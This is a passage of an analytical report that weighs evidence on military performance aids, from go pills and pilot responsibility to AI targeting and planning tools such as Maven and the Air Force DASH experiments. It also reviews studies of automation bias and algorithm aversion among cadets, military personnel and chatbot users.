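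The behaviour of other pilots gives a little more evidence. Umbach was using the same drug on the same flight and urged caution. Sargeant testified that in the whole air campaign over Afghanistan, no other aircraft had attacked immediately after its crew spotted ground fire. Some of those crews had presumably taken go pills too. If the pills commonly made pilots attack in haste, there should have been more such attacks. A rare effect, or one that appears only in some people, would not show up in this comparison.

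Better records could have produced an estimate. Among mistaken attacks by pilots who had taken the pill, the share due to the pill is roughly

share due to the pill = (rate with the pill − rate without it) / rate with the pill

Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots who see ground fire mistakenly attack friendly troops 2 times in 10,000 with the pill and 1 time in 10,000 without it. The pill would then account for about half of the attacks by pilots who took it. If it instead prevented mistakes by keeping pilots alert, that share would be negative. Nobody knows either rate. To tell two such rates apart reliably, the Air Force would need records of more than 200,000 encounters with the pill and as many without it, far more than any campaign would supply. Researchers could produce mistakes much more often in a simulator, where they could keep pilots awake, give them dextroamphetamine or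 a placebo at random, and show them ambiguous lights through night vision goggles.

Even a good experiment could give only a probability that the drug changed what Schmidt did. An engineer can rerun a computer program with one input changed, but no one could repeat Schmidt's flight over Kandahar with the same fatigue and briefing and no drug. The boards could establish that he had taken the drug, but not what he would have done otherwise.

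### Is a pilot on a stimulant less responsible?

In *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military* (2008), the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale argues that armed forces should not use an enhancement that undermines the moral responsibility of the people who take it, even if it is medically safe. A military that claims to fight ethically needs members who can answer for what they do. Responsibility also matters to the service members, because without it they cannot feel guilt and remorse in the ordinary way, and Wolfendale considers those feelings important for moral growth and psychological well-being.

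Her argument is about which enhancements a military may adopt, and whether it counts against go pills depends on how they affect judgement. A drug that only keeps a tired pilot alert helps the pilot weigh an order, and so makes the pilot, if anything, more responsible. Lipman described two other effects, which would excuse Schmidt to different degrees. If the drug made a short burst of fire seem long, Schmidt was acting on a false belief about the threat, much like a pilot with a faulty instrument. If it only made him act sooner, he could still hear the order to hold fire and could have flown away.

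The usual reply is that someone who knowingly takes a drug is responsible for what follows, as a drunk driver is. The driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink and knew the danger. Philosophers call this argument tracing, because it traces responsibility for an impaired act to an earlier, unimpaired choice.

Tracing works well for a pilot who doubles his dose or ignores a bad reaction during the ground trial, but less well for one who follows the rules. Drunk drivers know that alcohol impairs driving, but Schmidt's service told its pilots that the pill would make them safer, and Ritter compared it to a couple of cups of coffee. The consent form warned of euphoria, so Schmidt had some notice that the drug could affect his mind, but he had no reason to expect that it might distort his sense of how long gunfire lasted. Drunk drivers could also have taken a taxi, whereas pilots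 who declined the pills risked being taken off the mission.

If earlier choices can make someone responsible for the bombing, the people who approved the drug and the schedule share that responsibility. They knew more about amphetamine than the pilots did, and they could have paid for the research that Saltzgaber and Miller found missing. Schmidt's superiors could be held responsible for sending him on a flight for which they expected him to need a stimulant, and he could still be held responsible for attacking after an order to hold fire.

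## Do AI aids improve decisions in command?

AI aids help a small staff find targets and draft plans much faster. In one American experiment, the best tool also produced workable plans about twice as often as people did. The published figures mostly measure time taken and the number of targets and options, so they do not show whether commanders who use such aids make better decisions.

Speed is the time a staff needs, and volume is the number of targets or plans it gets through. Decision quality is how good the commander's final choice is, given what anyone could have known at the time. An aid can make a staff faster and more productive without making the commander's choices better.

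### From a sensor to a target

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI aid for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most of the steps. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. At U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The staff then narrow the candidates to lawful, valid targets and rank them, as Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition*. When an officer picks a target,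 an algorithm suggests and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and sends the request up the chain of command for approval.

Anthropic's Claude has supplied the system's language functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. In 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their products for the military, and Anthropic went to court. If another company's model replaces Claude, the results staffs got with Claude may not apply to it.

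Much of the gain comes from reducing clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Officers might make better decisions if they use the time saved to examine each target more carefully rather than to process more targets.

Analysts have good reason to check the labels. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. American officials cited in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* said Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain where weather changes the landscape abruptly. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted and had then worked with the developers to improve it. CSIS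 writes that the system as a whole has improved dramatically since 2024, so these figures may understate what it can do now.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven comes from Probasco, a researcher at CSET. She writes that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, using Maven, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had the help of more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

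Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She studied how the Army and its contractors built the software, and left out details of its use because the system was in operation. She therefore does not say whether "performance" in the comparison meant targets per hour, time from detection to strike or the share of targets that were correct. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps achieved its result in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

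The head counts may not be comparable either. Probasco counts the people in the new cell but the whole staff that supported the old one, and at least 21 companies helped build the software. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, has since said that the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a news site citing The Economist. Planning a whole operation is a different job from running a targeting cell, so both ratios could be right.

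Even if Probasco's figure is exact, it shows only that far fewer people achieved the same performance. It is not evidence that their decisions were better.

Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If the members of a 20-person cell did nothing else and each worked alone, they would have 72 seconds for each target. Newswav reports that the system can already make 1,000 recommendations an hour, but people still have to judge them.

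### The war with Iran

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and says one can assume that Maven played a central part. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

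The pace of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets planners had listed before the war. A count of strikes measures volume, and it includes mistakes. The first day's total included a school, according to media reports that Al-Monitor cites.

CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement, because people can check the AI's labels in the same software. But only a comparison of error rates with and without the system could show that quality held up.

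*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the war. He may be right, but his claim has the same weakness as the pilots' praise for go pills, because nobody can observe how many aircraft the same missions would have lost without the tool.

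### The Air Force's planning experiments

The U.S. Air Force has produced better evidence in a series of experiments called DASH. In each one, programmers from several companies and one Air Force team spend about two weeks building AI tools for part of the work of battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then work through simulated problems. The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous and does not name the models in its reports, so it is hard to match the results to a particular generation of AI. In May 2026 it ran a larger version, called MASH, which linked three tools.

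| Experiment | Task | Speed and volume | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Responding to events, such as a target to strike or aircraft to refuel | 7 times faster, with 3 times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing a weapon for a target | Answers in under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options | Accuracy on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
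| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying events, matching weapons to them and drafting courses of action | 5 or 6 tasks in the time one used to take, by one officer's account | No error rate reported |

In the first experiment, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The staff had therefore already practised when they used the AI. The unrandomised F-117 trial of modafinil may have the same weakness. Practice alone is unlikely to make a staff seven times faster, but it could explain part of the gain.

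Even with equal error rates, a staff that uses an aid to decide faster will make more mistakes an hour. If a staff chooses 10 targets an hour and gets 10 percent wrong, it makes one mistake an hour. If an aid lets the same staff choose 30 an hour at the same error rate, the staff makes three.

Officials gave differing figures for how much faster the software was than people in the second experiment. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software therefore delivered its set of plans about 120 times faster and, by Breaking Defense's arithmetic, was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at only sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle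 management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

A commander also has to wait for someone to check the plans. If an officer spent one minute checking each of the ten, the total time would rise from eight seconds to just over ten minutes. The staff would then be about 1.6 times as fast as people working alone, assuming the 16 minutes those people took already included checking.

The plans did need checking. General Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that some were not completely viable. In one example he gave, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Anyone who did not consider the weather would find such a plan sensible. He blamed the short development time. Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised one tool's validity from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

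Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read. The tools ranked their solutions, so an officer depends mainly on the quality of the first few, which a validity rate across all the solutions does not measure.

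### What the 97 percent means

The third experiment produced the strongest result for AI. The Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The organisers also watched for hallucinations, meaning facts that a model makes up, and saw none.

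Part of that lead may be luck, because seven teams took part and Henley gives a score only for the best tool. Suppose that seven equally good tools each drafted 30 plans, and that every plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable (these figures are invented). The top scorer would reach about 93 percent on average, although it was no better than the other six. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 49 points, so at least one tool probably did outperform the people on this test. The average tool may have done much worse than the best one.

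The human planners were also at a disadvantage. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put them under stress and outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems that mixed air, space, sea and electronic warfare, after reading about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. Most knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. An experienced staff with specialists from each service might have scored well above 48 percent. The result is good evidence that an aid can help people working outside their expertise, much as the drug trials mainly showed benefits for people who had missed a night's sleep. It is weaker evidence that an aid would help a commander with a full staff and a familiar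 problem.

The winning tool's developers had also helped it by cleaning every spreadsheet and rewriting the briefing documents so that the software could use them. The simulation did not fully include weather, the factor behind General Claude's example two months earlier. Human operators announced the weather's effects, such as an airfield closure, by hand. The 97 percent result therefore does not show that the programmers had solved the problem in that example.

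A viable plan may also be far from the best one. Scoring plans as viable or not is like checking the weight limit in the knapsack experiment without adding up the value of the items. Henley does not say who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97 percent of the time and made errors that were independent of each other, it would get the whole chain right about 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³). People checking the work between steps would catch some errors, but the checking would use up some of the time the software saved.

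The MASH experiment did link three of the steps. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund reported faster decisions and more options but said the analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that Air Force scientists concluded that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's mental resources, but it gives no speeds or error rates.

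Ohlund said after the third experiment that none of its tools was ready for operational use. AI models have improved a lot since then, so tools built on current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

### How an aid might improve judgement

One argument for AI aids is that they could help commanders develop and check their intuition. Sjøgren interviewed 30 serving and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, and concluded in 2022 that they make the main choices in planning by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition here means the trained recognition that lets a radiologist read an X-ray at a glance. It works only in the field where a person acquired it, and it takes long practice in conditions where mistakes are safe and people examine why a plan worked. War seldom offers such conditions. In peacetime, an aid could provide practice by generating scenarios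 and playing the enemy. In war, it could show commanders an option that their first impression had excluded.

Some participants in the second DASH experiment described that last benefit. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued the software for suggesting options he would not have considered. His account is only an anecdote, but a wider choice of options can improve a decision in a way that listing familiar ones faster cannot.

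Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that AI changes who does which part of a staff's thinking. Machines sort data, spot anomalies and suggest explanations, while people interpret the situation, weigh risks and decide. In his example, a model flags armoured vehicles that are too widely spaced for defence but too irregularly spaced for attack. Soldiers guess that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They tell the model to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation, and it updates its assessment as reports come in. Without the model, they might have dismissed the odd spacing as noise.

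The example is hypothetical, but it shows how an aid could improve a decision by prompting the staff to ask a question they would have missed. But the staff may also waste hours on a pattern that means nothing. Someone would have to count the useful and false alerts to find out which happens more often.

An analyst can check whether a model has labelled a tank correctly, but a plan from an AI aid is as hard to grade as one from a staff, even after the event. Pfaff warns that when advice is hard to grade, officers tend to trust what matches their own experience, which can reinforce their biases. He proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its environment. He would measure whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and leads to better decisions over time as feedback comes in. The last measure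 is closest to what a commander needs to know, but the two-week DASH experiments were too short to test it.

### Scope, data and skill

CSET researchers Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) accept in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI aids can help commanders, but warn that success in one setting may not carry over to another. AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. The researchers give the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the 2020 pandemic changed people's habits. An enemy has a strong incentive to cause such a change deliberately. Probasco and colleagues also cite research showing that, apart from those based on physics, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated.

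A tool with a narrow job, such as working out what a sniper can see from a given point, is much easier to test than an assistant that identifies units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends orders to drones. Probasco and colleagues worry that the assistant's conversational manner will encourage officers to use it for tasks nobody has tested it on.

Data may limit the benefit of AI aids more than the models do. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* examines two other kinds of planning, including the 72-hour cycle that American forces have used for decades to plan each day's flights. It finds that AI aids could make this work faster and more flexible with fewer people, and that the main obstacle is getting the data. Individual units keep much of it in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets, which each unit formats differently. In the third DASH experiment, the winning company cleaned its data before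 the test began. A headquarters at war would have to keep cleaning its data as it changed, while the enemy tried to corrupt it.

The quality of the final decision also depends on the officer's skill. Language models can state errors confidently and invent reasons for them, as CSET warns, so a user needs enough knowledge to doubt a fluent answer. The people who gain most from an aid may be the least able to do this. An airman who knows little about electronic warfare benefits from a plan that includes a jammer, but may not notice that it is the wrong jammer. An aid that is usually right could still improve that airman's decisions on average, provided that users do not accept too much of its wrong advice, a risk that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested on West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?*

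## Do officers trust AI advice too much, or too little?

In experiments, military people have mostly been wary of AI advice. West Point cadets seldom gave up a right answer when a machine's advice contradicted it, and Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from software rather than human intelligence officers. But the cadets had to give their own answers before they saw any advice. Civilians who could ask a chatbot for help with tricky puzzles straight away usually followed its advice, even when the advice was wrong.

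### Errors in both directions

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an officer to accept a wrong recommendation (an error of commission), such as approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher, or to miss a real launcher because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results.

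Omissions are harder to catch than wrong recommendations, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look. A wrong recommendation contains a claim that someone can check. One example is the false AI intelligence about a Chinese ship, which *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says came to light in September 2026.

An officer can accept a wrong recommendation without being biased. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and the officer cannot check it, following it is sensible even though one recommendation in twenty will be wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) is concerned with people who favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. To detect this bias, an experiment has to give people enough information to spot the system's mistake.

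### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues did this with pictures of aircraft. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take part, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants decided whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey varied at random whether the recommendation was right. It also varied whether the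 adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). By the paper's count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and members of the public in 45.1 percent.

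The two lower figures understate how often people followed bad advice, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes toward it.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should correct for some of this difference, but five rounds give only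 a rough measure of skill.

Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but the second depends on how much people trust a machine, which chatbots may have changed.

The cadets did hold more cautious opinions than the public. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. The cadets were also both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers.

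Familiarity with AI does not explain the cadets' lower error rate very well. In the earlier survey of 9,000 adults that included the 702, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The cadets scored higher on AI background than the matched public, which would put them further along that curve. But in the newer analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for which group a person belonged to.

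Kahn and colleagues also take the cadets' response to the adviser's description as a sign of good calibration. Across all the rounds, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew. But in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others, so the cadets were relying on a description that did not predict accuracy. In a headquarters, that description would come from the developer or whoever ran the tests.

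The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer. It also gave young people a ten-second task with only a little course credit at stake. A commander who has worked with the same aid for months, and whose staff has already built a plan around its output, may respond differently.

### Did cadets really reject 44 percent of good advice?

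The paper's count of rejections almost certainly doesn't measure how often cadets rejected correct AI advice, because it includes every round in which the AI was right and the cadet did not switch. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the AI agree had no reason to switch, but that round seems to count as a rejection too.

The numbers support this reading. Four of the nine versions of each round used AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 AI rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9). The paper analyses 516, so it must have included nearly all of them, including those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The AI was right in roughly 258 of these, or half. If cadets had truly rejected correct advice in 229 of those 258, their final answers would have been wrong 89 percent of the time, which is not believable of people who got 77 percent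 right in practice.

A better estimate requires the accuracy of the cadets' first answers, which the paper does not report for these rounds. If it matched their practice score of 77 percent, the AI would have confirmed a correct first answer in about 199 of the 258 rounds. In the other 59, correct advice would have contradicted a wrong answer, and the cadets would have rejected it in about 30, or half. This rejection rate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. It would be about 62 percent if 70 percent of first answers were right, and about 26 percent if 85 percent were right.

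The cadets look better under the same assumption. Wrong advice would have contradicted a correct first answer in about 199 rounds, and cadets changed their answer in 20 of them. They would therefore have changed a wrong answer on good advice about half the time, but a right answer on bad advice only about one time in ten. On these estimates, they used the advice imperfectly but were far from blindly trusting or rejecting it.

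If members of the public got 52 percent of their first answers right, they would have rejected about 80 percent of the correct advice that contradicted them. The paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms may therefore also result from its counting method.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a task closer to real targeting. Its experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed copy of a targeting aid in real use. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendation reduced this aversion.

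In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying too much on a single study.

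A lower approval rate for the software's targets was a fault only if those targets were as good as the ones chosen by people. If officers suspected that they were not, it was reasonable to be cautious about a strike that might kill many civilians. More detail does not necessarily lead to better decisions either, because it may help officers find a mistake or simply persuade them.

These results seem to conflict with some accounts of the war in Gaza. Press reports described operators approving suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably mistaken, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, individual operators' wariness may have made little difference. An officer can distrust a system and still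 approve its targets because their scores meet the threshold set by standing procedure. Kahn and colleagues treat that as an organisational failure rather than automation bias among operators.

Senior officers also say their trust depends on what an AI system is for. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was used for purposes other than killing, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it, and when it was subject to international oversight. These officers are much closer to command than cadets are, but they were answering questions about imaginary systems, and the survey did not test whether they would catch a real system's mistake.

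### When people can see for themselves

An Australian experiment found neither bias towards AI advice nor aversion to it. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes how 81 trainee officers watched short films of the view through a remote-controlled gun's sight. In each film, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached friendly troops, and the trainees decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

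The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. What the stranger was carrying mattered much more in most versions. The trainees had been warned in the instructions that labels could be mistaken, so they may have ignored all the labels. The estimates are also imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

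Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer to rely on what they can see for themselves. If so, the result would apply less to command. A gunner can look at the person in the sight, but a commander who receives a ranked list of targets sees only other people's and machines' interpretations of the evidence. Users may find an aid most persuasive when they have the least to compare it with.

### The Vincennes

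Ignoring correct data from a machine can also kill people. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

The Navy's 1988 inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members in the combat information centre reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident.

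But Aegis supplied an altitude, a speed and a code, and the crew had to work out from these whether the aircraft was an airliner. The altitude appeared as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. One crew member had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, so the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

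The Vincennes crew disregarded correct machine data, but the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nobody considered a machine's advice and rejected it. An aid that put the conclusion in words, such as "climbing, probably civilian", might have changed the crew's expectation, but it would have made matters worse if the conclusion had been wrong.

### How much trust is the right amount?

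A simple formula shows how the accuracy of an aid and the habits of its users combine:

accuracy with the aid = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* is how often the person is right in those cases, and *w* is how often the person is right when the AI is wrong. Algorithm aversion lowers *c*, and automation bias lowers *w* because people accept mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

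The table uses invented figures to compare two ways an officer might use an aid. Without help, this officer gets 80 percent of decisions right.

| User | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting (c = 0.98, w = 0.30) | 94.6% | 77.6% |
| Sceptical (c = 0.85, w = 0.75) | 84.5% | 82.0% |

The trusting officer gains nearly 15 points from the better aid, but does worse with the weaker one than with no aid. An aid is worth having for that officer only if it is right at least 73.5 percent of the time. The sceptical officer gains a little from both aids, but misses most of the better one's potential benefit.

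An officer therefore needs to know how accurate the aid is in current conditions. This is hard because accuracy can change quickly, as soldiers working with Maven found when the weather shifted.

The values of *c* and *w* also change. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Long use of a good aid may therefore make people worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose that *w* falls from 0.30 to 0.10 as a result. While the aid stays 95 percent accurate, the officer hardly notices, because overall accuracy drops only from 94.6 to 93.6 percent. If an enemy then finds a way to fool the software and cuts its accuracy to 70 percent, the officer's accuracy falls to 71.6 percent, well below the 80 percent the officer achieves unaided.

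### Civilians with a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania measured all three quantities in the formula. They gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

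People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time.

That last figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points.

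By the formula, these figures imply that people using a chatbot that was right half the time would have had an overall accuracy of about 51 percent, which is still better than working alone. People were so bad at these puzzles that even a poor adviser would have helped on average. Such an adviser could do much more harm to a staff that already gets four decisions in five right.

These people followed wrong advice much more readily than the cadets, perhaps because they were not soldiers, but the tasks also differed. The cadets committed to an answer first, then saw a recommendation with no explanation, which they could check against a picture. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before thinking about the puzzle, and got a fluent explanation with the answer. An officer who asks a language model to draft a course of action is in a position more like theirs.

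In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people under that limit who used the chatbot regularly, accuracy was 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Those people had chosen to use it and trusted AI more than the others did, so the comparison with unaided work is not exact. The results still suggest that an aid helps most, and can do the most damage, when a staff has the least time to check it.

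### Does an aid make people too sure of themselves?

In the first experiment, the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 percent on average, nearly 12 points higher than the 65.3 percent for people without it. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people who had it were right about 51 percent of the time, some 5 points more than people working alone. By the measure used earlier for the drugs, stated confidence minus accuracy, people were overconfident by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 without it.

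Modafinil seems to have had much the same effect on the sleepless volunteers in the Canadian laboratory, who performed better but overrated themselves. In both cases, the real improvement may have made the excess confidence harder to notice. Shaw and Nave suggest that people who adopt a chatbot's reasoning may come to regard it as their own, whereas someone who has taken a pill can say what it was and when it should wear off.

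The confidence rating covered all seven puzzles at once, and ratings of that kind tend to be high. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately. Their confidence averaged 82.2 percent on puzzles where they could use the chatbot and 77.5 percent on one where they could not, and it was no lower when the chatbot was wrong. Higher confidence still went with a better chance of being right, but it was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had misled them. An officer who checks whatever feels doubtful would therefore tend to miss the aid's mistakes.

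The chatbot was an older model, GPT-4o, and its errors were planted. Current models would rarely get such puzzles wrong on their own, but their errors on harder problems can be just as fluent.

### Do skills fade?

The most direct evidence so far comes from doctors. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which found that repeatedly deferring to an AI aid can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. Reading medical images resembles some of an intelligence analyst's work, but it is very different from planning a campaign.

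So far there is more argument than evidence about how AI aids affect command. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, discuss what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to take in a whole situation at a glance. They argue that officers acquire it through practice and keep it through experience, so an aid that puts the picture together for them removes the practice. They add that if everyone uses the same models, officers lose the variety of views that would let one of them notice what the model has missed. Dobos and colleagues describe a similar worry about moral judgement, which many ethicists regard as a skill that weakens without use.

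The argument is plausible, but it may not apply equally to all officers. A colonel who planned operations for twenty years before the software arrived has a skill that might fade, while a lieutenant who has always had the software may never acquire it. A test of decline would not detect the lieutenant's lack of skill, because there would be no earlier level for comparison.

Researchers are only beginning to test soldiers for such effects, although militaries have used satellite navigation for decades. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a year-long study that will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. An army could get an earlier answer about AI aids by testing how its planners perform without the software, once before issuing it and then every year.

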